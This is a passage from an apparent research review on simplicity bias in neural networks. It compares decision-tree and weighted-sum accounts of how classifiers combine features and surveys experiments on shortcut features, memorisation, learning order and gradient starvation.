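No strict tree can produce this pattern. If the digit still counts as a 1 at strength 0.3, the last prediction should be "cat", and if it doesn't, the second prediction should already be "dog". In one of Birnbaum's experiments with gambles, 11 per cent of people chose the safe gamble at first. One change alone raised this to 33 per cent and another alone raised it to 22 per cent, but both together raised it to 79 per cent.

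In a network, t is hard to vary. Raising a photograph's contrast may not increase the network's evidence for "dog". A better method is to show the network many dog photographs with a blank digit and sort them by how far the logit for "dog" exceeds the logit for "cat". If the gap is never large, the digit has little to override and the test can't distinguish the accounts. The digit's contribution also may not be proportional to k, in which case the switching point won't equal t/5, but it should still move with t if the weighted-sum account is right.

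The strict tree is wrong if the switching point moves steadily as the gap grows, and the weighted sum is wrong if the point stays in place while the gap becomes several times larger. Researchers should fade both digits, because a tree might treat a blank as "not a 1" and always send it to the branch for digit 2.

Du's existing results allow an easier first check. Of the 4,000 test images with digit 1, about 11 got a label other than "automobile" or "cat". If the network follows a strict tree, it must have misread the digit in these images, so their 1s should be badly written. If it uses a weighted sum, the images should also include some with unusually clear dogs and trucks.

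### Different questions on different branches

In the main dataset, both branches lead to the same second question, whether the photograph shows a vehicle or an animal. Testing whether a network uses a feature only on the branch where it matters requires branches with different second questions.

Suppose every image has a digit, a photograph of an automobile or a cat, and a red or blue border. The label names the object if the digit is 1 and the border colour if the digit is 2. A tree that starts with the digit needs four leaves, while one that starts with the object needs six, because the questions about the digit and the border have to appear under both "automobile" and "cat". Both trees give the same labels, but the digit is the only feature that matters for every image, which is a good reason to put it first.

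Du's dataset of patches and digits comes close to this design. The upper-left patch appeared with 1 and 2, and the lower-right patch with 7 and 9. When a 7 or a 9 appeared with the upper-left patch instead, the network labelled many of them "2", which they resemble more than "1". The difference between a 7 and a 9 therefore matters a great deal on the lower-right branch but little on the upper-left branch.

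The weighted sum can also fit the border dataset. The digit adds 10 to its two labels, the object adds 5 to "automobile" or "cat", and the border adds 5 to "red" or "blue". To tell the two accounts apart, we can change the border of a cat image with digit 1 from blue to red. In a strict tree whose leaves hold fixed scores, this changes no logits. In the weighted sum, it raises "red" by 5 and lowers "blue" by 5, although "cat" still has the highest logit, at 15.

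If no logit changes, the weighted sum is wrong, as long as the border affects the logits when the digit is a 2. If the logits for "red" and "blue" change, the tree's fixed scores are wrong, but Du's claim about labels could still be true.

Similarly, people's confidence and speed can reveal information that their choices don't. *How the expertise heuristic accelerates decision-making and credibility judgments in social media* reports that additional cues changed how quickly and confidently people decided, although the expertise heuristic should have needed only one cue. *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions* (Platzer and Bröder, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion about conspicuous cues that are poor guides to the answer.

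A small change to the border dataset makes it impossible for a weighted sum to learn. Instead of four labels, use only "yes" and "no". With digit 1, automobiles are "yes" and cats are "no". With digit 2, red borders are "yes" and blue ones are "no". Four of the eight combinations cause the problem:

| Digit | Object and border | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | automobile, blue | yes |
| 1 | cat, red | no |
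| 2 | automobile, blue | no |
| 2 | cat, red | yes |

To classify every combination correctly, a weighted sum of evidence for "yes" would have to be higher for the blue automobile than for the red cat when the digit is 1, and lower when the digit is 2. This is impossible because a given digit adds the same amount to the sum for both images. The best weighted sum gets seven of the eight combinations right, or 87.5 per cent if they are equally common.

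A network that labels all eight correctly is therefore not a weighted sum of these features. This shows only that a network can make one feature's effect depend on another when the labels require it. The labels in Du's data don't require it, so the version with four labels is better evidence of what a network does when a decision tree and a weighted sum both fit.

### Testing for interaction

Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. We can look for this in Du's main dataset without making any new images. Let G(s, c) be the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "automobile", and compare a dog photograph with a truck photograph under each digit:

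I = [G(1, dog) − G(1, truck)] − [G(2, dog) − G(2, truck)]

In the weighted sum, replacing the truck with the dog raises the gap from −3 to 3 under either digit, so I = 6 − 6 = 0. Suppose instead a network uses the photograph in the same way when the digit is a 1, but gives "cat" and "automobile" the same fixed low score when the digit is a 2. The photograph then has no effect on the gap under a 2, so I = 6 − 0 = 6.

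The formula uses the difference between two logits because adding the same amount to every logit of an image doesn't change its probabilities. Using the probabilities themselves would be a mistake, because they can suggest a strong interaction even when the contributions to the logits just add up. In the weighted sum, for example, replacing the truck with the dog raises the probability of "cat" from about 5 to 95 per cent under digit 1, but leaves it close to zero under digit 2.

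If I were near zero across many photographs, that would rule out a tree with fixed scores for the excluded labels. A clearly nonzero I would rule out the weighted sum, but the network still might not be a tree. For example, digit 2 might halve the photograph's effect on "cat" and "automobile", which would give I = 3. The size of I is therefore more informative than whether it is zero. Dividing I by the photograph's effect under digit 1 gives 0 for the weighted sum, 0.5 for the network that halves the effect and 1 for the tree with fixed scores.

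Unlike Birnbaum's students, a trained network normally gives the same answer every time for the same photograph, so repeating photographs doesn't help estimate the error. The comparison needs many photographs and several networks trained from different random starting weights.

### Soft trees and other intermediate cases

Suppose that a soft tree, like Frosst and Hinton's, treats a faded 1 as a 1 with probability k, and that it then uses the photograph to choose between the two labels on each branch. For a dog photograph,

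P(cat) = k × exp(3t) / (exp(3t) + 1)

P(dog) = (1 − k) × exp(5t) / (exp(5t) + 1)

The table shows the digit strength at which each model switches from "cat" to "dog", if the strict tree's cut-off is 0.5.

| Photograph t | Weighted sum | Strict tree | Soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The soft tree's switching point barely moves because the photograph only affects how probability is divided within each branch. Making the dog clearer shifts probability away from "truck" on one branch and "automobile" on the other, but it doesn't make the branch for digit 2 more likely.

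The interaction test, by contrast, makes this soft tree look like a weighted sum, because I is zero for both. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the tree's log probability for each label is one term from the digit plus one from the photograph. Changing the border of a cat image with a 1 would also change the scores for "red" and "blue", because the border still determines how the small probability of their branch is divided between them.

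Unlike in the weighted sum, the combined probability of a branch's labels in this soft tree depends only on the digit. In the weighted sum, strengthening the red border's evidence from 5 to 12 raises the combined probability of "red" and "blue" from about 0.005 per cent to 4.7 per cent, even though the digit is still a 1. If changing the photograph or the border changes a branch's total while the digit stays the same, this kind of soft tree is the wrong description of the network's predictions.

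A soft tree approaches the strict tree as its first question becomes more decisive, and the weighted sum approaches it as the digit's weight increases without limit. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) proves a related result about take-the-best. The paper starts with a form of linear regression that accounts for the overlap between cues, and adds a prior assumption that suppresses information about the overlap. As the assumption becomes infinitely strong, the model's choices become those of take-the-best.

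On all 20 datasets that Parpart and colleagues tried, models between the two extremes predicted best. They add that take-the-best might fit people's choices only because it closely mimics a more sophisticated strategy. The tree may fit Du's network for the same reason.

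## What networks do when the simple feature leaves cases undecided

A decision tree moves on to its next question whenever more than one label is still possible. In Du's main dataset this happens for every image, because each digit goes with two labels. More often, a simple feature is enough to predict the label for most examples but not all, as grass is for cows. Networks trained on such data often learn only the simple feature and memorise the training examples it gets wrong. They are more likely to learn a second feature when many examples need it and memorising them is difficult.

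### Scrambling one feature at a time

Shah and colleagues use a randomised-feature test to find out which features a network depends on. The test replaces one feature's value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random. Everything else stays the same, including the correct label. The feature still takes ordinary values, but they no longer carry information about the label. For a feature S, the score is

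accuracy with S scrambled = Pr[f(x̃_S, x_R) = y]

where f is the network, x̃_S is the borrowed value, x_R is the rest of the original example and y is its label. With two equally common labels, a network that uses only S falls to 50 per cent, because half of the borrowed values come from examples with the other label. A network that ignores S keeps its original accuracy.

The first experiment applied the test to data in which every feature determined the label. Each example had 50 numbers. One was simple, with values above 0.1 for one label and below −0.1 for the other. The other 49 were "5-slabs", in which the two labels alternate across five bands of values, so a single threshold cannot separate them. Scrambling the simple number reduced the accuracy of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to chance, while scrambling all 49 slabs at once had no effect. A larger network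 gave the same result with 249 complex features.

The result was the same for images that stacked a digit on a photograph. One class paired a 0 with an automobile, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Shah and colleagues measured how well each network's scores separated the two classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Four standard image classifiers, including ResNet-50, scored between 0.50 and 0.52 with the digits scrambled and 1.00 with the photographs scrambled. One of these networks reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when given only the photographs, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

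Scrambling the complex features also left the distribution of logits almost unchanged. If the networks had given the photographs even a small weight, scrambling should have shifted the logits, even if no labels changed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports a contrary finding because it defines features as the strongest components of what the networks learned.

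A one-question tree describes these networks well. But the simple feature always determines the label in this experiment, so the results cannot show whether a network would use another question if the first left the label undecided.

### A simple feature that is right 95 per cent of the time

A decision tree for Shah and colleagues' harder dataset needs a second question. For 90 per cent of the examples, the simple number still lies above 0.1 or below −0.1, depending on the label. For the other 10 per cent, it lies between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever the label. A threshold at zero gets half of these right by chance, so the simple number alone can reach 95 per cent accuracy. The other 49 numbers are 7-slabs, and each of them determines the label completely.

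A tree could classify every example correctly by using the simple number first and, if the value fell in the middle band, checking one of the slabs. It could identify the undecided cases from the simple number alone.

Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks of six sizes on 40,000 examples. For each size, they tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the one that did best on separate data. Test accuracy ranged from 94.0 to 94.9 per cent, so the networks did no better than chance in the middle band.

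The randomised-feature test confirms that they did not use the slabs there. Suppose we scramble the simple number for a network that works like the two-question tree. In 90 per cent of cases the borrowed value points to a label at random, which gives 50 per cent accuracy. In the other 10 per cent it falls in the middle band, so the tree checks a slab and gets the right answer. Overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55 per cent.

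| Model | Ordinary test (%) | Simple number scrambled (%) | Slabs scrambled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple number only | 95 | 50 | 95 |
| Two-question tree | 100 | 55 | 95 |
| One slab only | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Trained networks | 94.0–94.9 | 49.7–49.8 | unchanged |

This is direct evidence against the claim that a network uses the next feature whenever the simplest one leaves more than one label possible. The networks could have learned the slabs, since networks of the same sizes reached about 100 per cent accuracy when Shah and colleagues removed the simple number.

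The networks seem to have memorised the undecided training examples, because they label most of them correctly but do no better than guessing on new ones. About 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples lie in the undecided middle band. A network that used only the simple number would get about 2,000 of these wrong, for a training accuracy of 95 per cent. The actual training accuracies were between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent. Even at 98.4 per cent, a network gets at most 640 of the examples in the band wrong, so it must label at least 84 per cent of them correctly.

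Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, stopped the networks from memorising the exceptions, but the networks still didn't use the slabs. Their accuracy was then 95 per cent on both the training and the test data.

In Du's data, the digit leaves all 20,000 training images undecided, so a network that used only the digit would get about 10,000 wrong. In Shah and colleagues' data, a network that used only the simple number would get about 2,000 of 40,000 examples wrong. The two results are compatible if a network learns a second question only when enough examples depend on it.

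Another experiment by Shah and colleagues fits this explanation less well. When they raised the share of undecided examples to 50 per cent, the networks still used only the simple number and reached 75 per cent test accuracy. Averaging the predictions of up to ten networks didn't help, because the networks all made the same mistakes. However, Shah and colleagues deliberately kept this training set small enough for the networks to overfit, so it may have held too few examples for the networks to learn a 7-slab.

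### Exceptions that look like ordinary cases

In the data above, a value near zero marks an undecided case, but exceptions in photographs usually have no such mark. For example, a cow on a beach has the same kind of background as a seal on a beach, so the background doesn't show that the cow is an exception.

A single exception on each background stops a strict tree from ruling out either label. The tree should therefore ignore the background in such data and decide every image by the animal, even if the background predicts the label correctly 95 per cent of the time.

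Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds, varying how often the background matched the bird in training while keeping the bird itself 99 per cent predictive. As the background became more predictive, the networks did better on test images where it matched the bird and worse on images where it didn't. The strict tree predicts no such gap as long as the training set contains exceptions on both backgrounds. If a tree instead ignored exceptions below some cut-off, its behaviour should change at that cut-off, but the measured gap grew with the background's predictivity.

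Some use of the background is reasonable when the bird does not perfectly predict the label, but the networks' accuracy depended on the background far more than a statistically optimal classifier's did. Hermann and colleagues attribute the excess to availability and tested this by making the background harder to use. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each made the networks more accurate on mismatched images.

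They also measured the excess in artificial data with two imperfect features. One was right 90 per cent of the time. The other was less predictive but more available, because it appeared in the input with larger values. The measure, called shortcut bias, compares a network's reliance on the more available feature with that of the best possible classifier. It ranges from −1 to 1, with zero meaning equal reliance. One network scored 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while linear models had relatively little. Because neither feature settles any case, the best classifier weighs both, so the experiment tests how networks weigh features more than whether they form a tree.

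Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, derive one reason why exceptions have little influence. They analyse a linear network trained on data that form several groups. Suppose that the groups lie at distance 1 from the origin, in directions at right angles to one another, and that the examples in each group have variance σ². The trained network then gives the direction of a group with share π of the data a weight of size

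w = π / (σ² + π)

With σ² = 1, a group that follows the simple feature and makes up 45 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.31, while a group of exceptions that makes up 5 per cent gets 0.05. Both weights would be 1 if the examples within each group were identical, so the common groups dominate only because examples within a group vary. A linear network can't represent a tree, but Lim and colleagues found similar patterns in ResNet-18. They also note that networks can fit exceptions almost perfectly in training and still predict new ones badly, as in Shah and colleagues' middle band.

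Another explanation, from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), is that when two features are equally easy to learn, large networks favour the one that leaves fewer examples to memorise. Suppose that predicting from the background gives the wrong label for 500 of 10,000 training images, and that predicting from the animal gives the wrong label for 1,000 because some pictures are unclear. The network can fit every image by using the background and memorising 500 exceptions, or by using the animal and memorising 1,000. Using the background requires less memorisation, but it will fail when the animals appear against different backgrounds. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) adds that a small set of units is critical for memorising such exceptions.

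A network may keep using a spurious feature even after it learns the reliable one. *Complexity Matters* (2024) studied networks trained on strings of bits, with a simple spurious feature and a more complex feature that determined the label. The networks learned the spurious feature first, which slowed their learning of the complex one, and the spurious feature still influenced them after they had learned both. A strict tree would not need the spurious feature at that point. A weighted sum fits this result better because it can combine evidence from both features.

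### When a complex feature is worth its cost

The compression account of Marty and colleagues also predicts how much data a network needs before it changes features. If a rule takes L bits to describe and each of the N labels then takes another ℓ bits on average, the total is L + Nℓ. A complex feature is therefore worth using when

N × (ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex) > L_complex − L_simple

The left side is the amount of data times the saving per example, and the right side is the extra length needed to describe the complex rule. The left side grows with every example, while the right side stays fixed. With enough data, the network should therefore use the more predictive feature, however complex it is.

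Suppose the complex feature predicts every label with certainty but takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the simple one. The table shows how much data is needed, in four cases with two possible labels, before the complex feature saves enough bits on encoding the labels to make up for its longer description.

| Simple feature | Accuracy alone (%) | Bits left per example | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
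| Leaves two equally likely labels every time, as in Du's data | 50 | 1.00 | 2,000 |
| Wrong for 1 example in 4, with nothing to mark it | 75 | 0.81 | about 2,500 |
| Wrong for 1 example in 20, with nothing to mark it | 95 | 0.29 | about 7,000 |
| Uninformative for 1 example in 10, which it marks, as in Shah and colleagues' data | 95 | 0.10 | 20,000 |

The last two simple features are equally accurate but leave very different amounts to gain. Every prediction is slightly uncertain when nothing marks the exceptions, but when a value near zero marks them, the network can be certain about 90 per cent of the labels, and each of the remaining 10 per cent has 1 bit of uncertainty. Shah and colleagues' data therefore leave a tenth as much to gain per example as Du's.

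For Shah and colleagues' 40,000 examples, learning the 7-slab could save 4,000 bits. A network that guesses until it has seen n labels, and then predicts perfectly, uses about n bits to learn the feature. On this simplified account, learning a 7-slab saves bits overall only if the network can do it from fewer than about 4,000 examples. Shah and colleagues showed that 40,000 examples are enough when the slabs are the only features, but they don't report the smallest number that would be enough. Their result contradicts the description of a network as a tree that always moves on to the next feature, but it may be consistent with a network that moves on only when the saving is large enough.

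Marty and colleagues tested the trade-off on a task where networks judged whether a coloured digit was below 5. In one experiment, the digit always determined the label, and its colour agreed with the label 75 per cent of the time. They trained new networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units, on training sets of many sizes. To see which feature each network used, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured the fall in accuracy. The networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on the digit's shape when trained on more.

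They then varied how predictive and how complex the features were. For each version, they compared the training-set size at which the formula predicted a switch in the networks' main feature with the size at which the switch occurred. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 and were also close in value, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee.

The networks switched from colour to the digit gradually. The formula predicts an abrupt switch because it compares rules that each use a separate set of features. Near the switching point, the real networks used the digit but still got some information from colour, which is easier to explain as a change in weights than as a change in a tree's questions. With enough data, though, a network that follows the digit does what the strict tree predicts, since each colour has occurred with both labels.

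Their other main experiment comes closer to testing whether networks can learn a second question. A watermark showed which of two environments an image came from. In one environment, green meant the label was "below 5" and red meant it was "5 or above"; in the other, the colours were reversed. Neither colour nor watermark predicted the label alone, but together they always did. The digit was simpler to use but matched the label only 85 per cent of the time, because Marty and colleagues had flipped 15 per cent of the labels.

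Networks with a moderate amount of data relied on the digit. With more data, they switched to the combination of colour and watermark, although this required memorising 50 watermarks for each environment. No weighted sum of colour and watermark could represent this combination, because the watermark can reverse the effect of colour. Given enough data, networks can therefore learn a feature whose meaning depends on another feature, as in a branching rule. But the new rule replaced the digit instead of refining it, so the result does not support a tree that keeps the simplest feature at the top.

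### Five parities in a strict hierarchy

Paren built a dataset with five features, each more complex and more predictive than the one before. They are parities of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 bits, and they give the right label for 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the examples, respectively. Whenever one feature is wrong, all the simpler ones are wrong too.

| Share of examples (%) | Parities that give the right label |
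|---|---|
| 60 | all five |
| 10 | 6, 8, 10 and 12 bits |
| 10 | 8, 10 and 12 bits |
| 10 | 10 and 12 bits |
| 10 | 12 bits only |

Because of this nesting, a network can't do well by taking a vote among the weak features. In the last group, four of the five features predict the wrong label. To classify every example correctly, a network must rely on the 12-bit parity or memorise the examples on which the simpler features fail.

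In this dataset, each value of the 4-bit parity occurs with both labels, so the parity rules out neither label and doesn't show when its prediction is wrong. The same is true of the next three parities. A strict tree would therefore use the 12-bit parity for every example, with 100 per cent accuracy, even though the dataset looks ideal for a tree that goes from simple to complex features.

None of Paren's networks came close to that. A small transformer trained on 8,000 examples reached about 78 per cent, far above the best multilayer perceptron with the same amount of data. Most of those perceptrons had overfitted. With more data, the perceptrons did better than the transformers, which never fully fitted the training set. The 8-bit parity alone would give an accuracy close to 78 per cent, but other mixtures of features could too.

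The 12-bit parity is not too hard by itself. In separate experiments, both kinds of network learned a single parity of 16 bits from 8,000 examples. The simpler features might have stopped the networks from learning the 12-bit parity, but they also added bits to the input, which made the parity harder to find. There are 924 ways to choose the six bits that matter from a 12-bit input, and about 3.8 million ways to choose six from the hierarchical dataset's 40 bits. In tests with shorter inputs, Paren found that extra irrelevant bits usually had a smaller effect than the other factors, so the longer input probably isn't the whole explanation. Replacing the four simpler parities with random bits would separate the two causes.

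Another of Paren's datasets shows the role of memorisation more clearly. It combines five weak parities, each matching the label 60 per cent of the time, with a strong one that always matches it. Given 8,000 examples, both architectures reached about 99.9 per cent training accuracy. Yet they struggled to use the strong parity on new examples once it had 10 or more bits, unless the weak ones had only two bits each. As in Shah and colleagues' experiment, the networks could fit the training labels without using the feature that explained them.

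The networks did better with only two features. One was an 8-bit parity that was right 85 per cent of the time, and Paren varied the size and predictivity of the other. With 80,000 or more examples, both architectures learned to use the better feature in every case, though the transformers also got more training steps as the dataset grew. These results fit the trade-off between data and complexity. They also make it less likely that the networks failed with five features because they are generally unable to get past a simple parity.

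### When noise favours the simple rule

A network can also learn a simple rule because the complex feature is too unreliable to use. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) generated labels from clean strings of bits but trained networks on copies in which each bit had some chance of being flipped. They then used clean strings to test whether the networks had learned the original rule.

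A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the label is "yes" only if three bits are all 1, but the network sees a copy in which each bit has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. If the copy shows three 1s, the chance that all three were really 1 is only 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, so the best guess is still "no". In training, a network that ignores the input and always answers "no" would be right 87.5 per cent of the time, while one that applies the true rule to the noisy bits would be right about 83.6 per cent of the time.

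Peters and colleagues measured simplicity by sensitivity, which is the average number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. They trained transformers on 3,200 random rules, each depending on five to eight bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data and overfitted very little, but they usually failed on clean data. They did worse when the best rule for the noisy data was much simpler than the true rule.

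The simpler rule was often also more accurate on the training data, so this does not yet show a bias towards simplicity. Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a case in which the two rules were about equally accurate on noisy data but one was much simpler. The transformers learned the simpler rule instead of the true one. Adding a penalty for low sensitivity to the training objective let them learn the true rule, but only if the penalty had the right strength. LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, also failed to learn the true rule, but because they memorised the training data.

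The transformers succeeded on parities of a few bits and on majority votes among an odd number of bits, so they can combine several features. In these cases, the true rule is also the best one for noisy data, so simplicity and accuracy do not conflict in the same way. The failures show that noise can remove the benefit of combining features, and that a bias toward simplicity can determine which rule the transformers learn when the benefits are nearly equal.

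### When networks learn a second question

The clearest requirement is that enough examples depend on the additional feature. The total saving depends on the number of undecided examples, not the size of the training set, so 40,000 examples with 10 per cent undecided offer the same saving as 4,000 that are all undecided. The additional feature must also be reliable enough to reduce the remaining errors, and with high noise it may not be.

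Learning the feature must also be easier than memorising the undecided examples. Paren prevented memorisation by generating new examples at every training step. In the dataset with one strong and five weak parities, this made the multilayer perceptrons consistently more accurate. The transformers often did worse, so preventing memorisation is not enough for every architecture.

The transformers' problem was partly a lack of training time. After 10,000 steps, a transformer learning a single 18-bit parity reached 76 per cent accuracy on new data when trained on 8,000 examples, but only 50 per cent when trained on 80,000. It had not fitted the larger training set. After 100,000 steps on the same 80,000 examples, it reached 100 per cent. The trade-off between data and complexity assumes that training finds the best available rule, so it can predict a switch that a network isn't trained for long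 enough to make.

A network's initial weights also affect which features it uses. Shah and colleagues first trained networks to use 7-slabs, then continued training on data that also contained a simple feature. These networks kept some dependence on the slabs, unlike networks that started from random weights. But they also began to rely on the simple feature, even though the slabs already gave the right labels.

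The order of the examples can also matter, at least for people. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, some participants saw no exceptions at first and more in each later block, until exceptions made up half of the examples. Their odds of moving from the simple rule to the rule with exceptions were 2.23 times those of participants who saw the examples in other orders. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.18 to 4.24.

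A modified version of Du's dataset could test the main requirement directly. It would include digits 1 and 2, which each go with two labels, and four other digits, which each go with one. Researchers could then vary the share of training images that contain a 1 or a 2 and see whether the network still uses the photograph to choose between the two labels. A strict tree should use the photograph however small the share is. If using the photograph adds 2,000 bits and removes 1 bit per undecided image, the trade-off predicts that a network trained on 20,000 images will use it only when the share is above 10 per cent. Doubling the number of images should lower that threshold to 5 per cent.

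## Learned first, computed first, or given priority

A simple feature can come "first" because a network learns it early in training, computes it in an early layer, or gives it priority over other features when they point to different labels. Du's claim is about priority, but much of the research on simplicity bias measures when networks learn features or which layers compute them.

The table describes three possible networks that can detect both the background and the animal's shape.

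| Network | Learned earlier in training | Readable in an earlier layer | Label for a cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | background | background | seal |
| B | background | background | cow |
| C | shape | background | seal |

Most people would imagine network A. Network B also learned the background early, but later training gave shape more weight. Network C learned shape first, then trained on photographs in which the background was enough, and came to rely on the background instead. Similarly, when Shah and colleagues continued training networks that already used complex slabs, the networks also began to rely on the simple number. Only the last column shows priority, which can't be determined from the other two.

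### Simple rules early in training

The standard evidence about the order of learning comes from Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. They measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. Let F be the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the true label. I(F; Y) is the number of bits of information that F gives about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is the number of bits it still gives once we know L. The part that the linear classifier accounts for is

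μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

If the network always agrees with the linear classifier, the second term is zero and the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's success. Suppose instead that each is right 75 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated. The network's predictions then give about 0.19 bits of information about the label, and about 0.14 of those remain once we know L. The linear classifier still accounts for about 24 per cent of the network's success, just because both are often right, so the measure needs a baseline.

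In one task, Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When a network first performed as well as a linear classifier, that classifier accounted for 80 per cent of the network's success, compared with 31 per cent for a random classifier of equal accuracy. The 80 per cent is slightly high because they chose the linear classifier that best fitted the network at that point. They found the same pattern, but weaker, with more complex rules. A six-layer network accounted for 72 per cent of the early success of an 18-layer one, against a baseline of 40 per cent.

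They also report that networks "retain" the linear classifier, because μ stays high even after a network has fitted all its training examples. But a high μ doesn't show that the linear rule keeps its priority. A network that labelled every test image correctly would have the highest possible μ however it worked, because the linear classifier adds nothing once we know the right label. The 18-layer network was more than 90 per cent accurate, so it was close to that case.

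### Early features that lose their priority

We can also rank features by the statistics they depend on. The average brightness of each pixel in a class is a first-order statistic, and the way pairs of pixels vary together is a second-order one. Recognising an ear or a wheel requires higher-order statistics, which involve many pixels. Networks tend to learn lower-order statistics first. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found the same order even in image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

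Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this with conflicting cues. They edited images from one class so that their low-order statistics matched those of another, while the rest of the image still fit the original class. In one example, they adjusted the pixels of a photograph of a Pekinese dog to match the low-order statistics of the goldfish class. The grass became slightly darker and the fur slightly red, but the picture still clearly showed a dog.

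Early in training, the networks often classified images by their low-order statistics. After 1,024 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network gave more than 40 per cent of the edited CIFAR-10 images the label of the new class, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Later, the networks became much less sensitive to these statistics, and their accuracy on such tests often fell below that of random guessing. The networks had learned the low-order statistics first, but other features eventually outweighed them, as in network B.

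The decline was small for handwritten digits, probably because averages and pairwise relations are enough to produce a realistic digit. The decline doesn't refute Du's tree. The digit in Du's main dataset always rules out two labels, whereas many colours and brightness patterns rarely rule out any because they occur in several classes of photograph. But the experiment shows that we can't infer a trained network's priorities from the order in which it learned its features.

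Language models follow a similar course. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on random text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words) or of pairs of neighbouring tokens. The models predicted this text best after 64 to 256 training steps, got worse until about step 1,024, and then improved again, probably because they had learned to pick up the statistics of a passage while processing it. Similar performance early and late in training can therefore come from different computations.

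Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, trained transformers to fill in missing words. They then tested the models on artificial texts that kept only the relations among a limited number of words at a time, whether or not those words were neighbours. For about 20 passes through the training data, the models did about equally well on all these texts. After about 60 passes, they stopped improving on the texts with only simple relations but continued to improve on those with more complex ones. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that image generators also learn pairwise relations before higher-order ones.

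These results may reflect how often features appear rather than a preference for simplicity. *Position* suggests that networks might just learn frequent patterns first, and that these tend to be simple in natural data. Frequency could matter in Du's main dataset too, since each digit appears in half of the training images and each class of photograph in only a quarter. But it can't explain the result on the reversed dataset, where the network still followed the digit even though each class of photograph appeared more often than each digit.

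### Why learning can come in stages

During training, the error sometimes stays almost constant for a long time and then drops suddenly. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* attributes these plateaus to saddle points, where the error has no slope but a small move in the right direction would reduce it. The slope is close to zero near such a point, so training slows down before it escapes.

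A large network has saddle points at which it behaves like a smaller one. For example, if only one of its hidden units has any effect, it can do no better than a network with one hidden unit. Training can approach the best solution with one unit, stall there, and then move on to a solution that needs two.

The theory gives a formula for when the stages are distinct. In a simple linear network, each component of the solution initially grows in proportion to exp(st), where t is time and s measures how strongly that component of the input varies with the correct output. Suppose that the weights start at a small size ε, and that the two strongest components have strengths s₁ and s₂. When the first component reaches size 1, the second has reached approximately

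ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

If ε is 0.0001 and the second component is half as strong as the first, its size is 0.01, so the network learns the two in clearly separate stages. If the second component is 90 per cent as strong, its size is already about 0.4 and the stages overlap. Larger starting weights also make the stages less distinct. If ε is 0.1 and the second component is half as strong as the first, its size is about 0.32.

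In the linear case, the network first learns the component most strongly related to the output, which need not be simple in Du's sense. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) extends part of the theory to deep networks with small starting weights. On the fastest route away from the first saddle point, one component dominates the later layers. In layer ℓ it is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, so it is at least twice as large in layer 16.

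Features learned early can also make later ones easier to learn. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* studies this using the leap, which is the largest number of new inputs that a network must discover at once. If each input is +1 or −1, a network learning the product x₁x₂x₃ alone must discover three inputs together, so the leap is 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, called a staircase, contains the same product, but a network can discover x₁ first, then x₂ and then x₃, so the leap is 1.

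The paper conjectures that training time grows roughly as d to the power of the leap or 2, whichever is larger, where d is the number of inputs. It proves a version of this for certain two-layer networks. With 100 inputs, the staircase would take on the order of 10,000 steps and the product alone about a million, ignoring constants. The staircase's second term also has a branching structure, since x₁ determines whether x₂ raises or lowers the output.

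A network can still be learning while its error is on a plateau. Paren cites work from 2022 in which networks trained on parities made gradual internal progress that did not show in the error, then improved suddenly. A feature can therefore begin to reduce the error long after the network begins to learn it.

### How one feature starves another

A feature learned early can also stop a network from learning others. For an example with two possible labels, let m be the margin, the amount by which the correct label's logit exceeds the other one. The usual training loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), and the example's influence on the weights is proportional to

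1 / (1 + exp(m))

Before training, m is about 0 and this factor is 0.5. Once a simple feature has raised m to 5, the factor is about 0.007, roughly 75 times smaller. The reduction applies to every feature in the example, including those the network hasn't learned yet. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It analysed data in which one feature appeared in every example of a class and another in only some, and found that the common feature slowed the learning of the rarer one.

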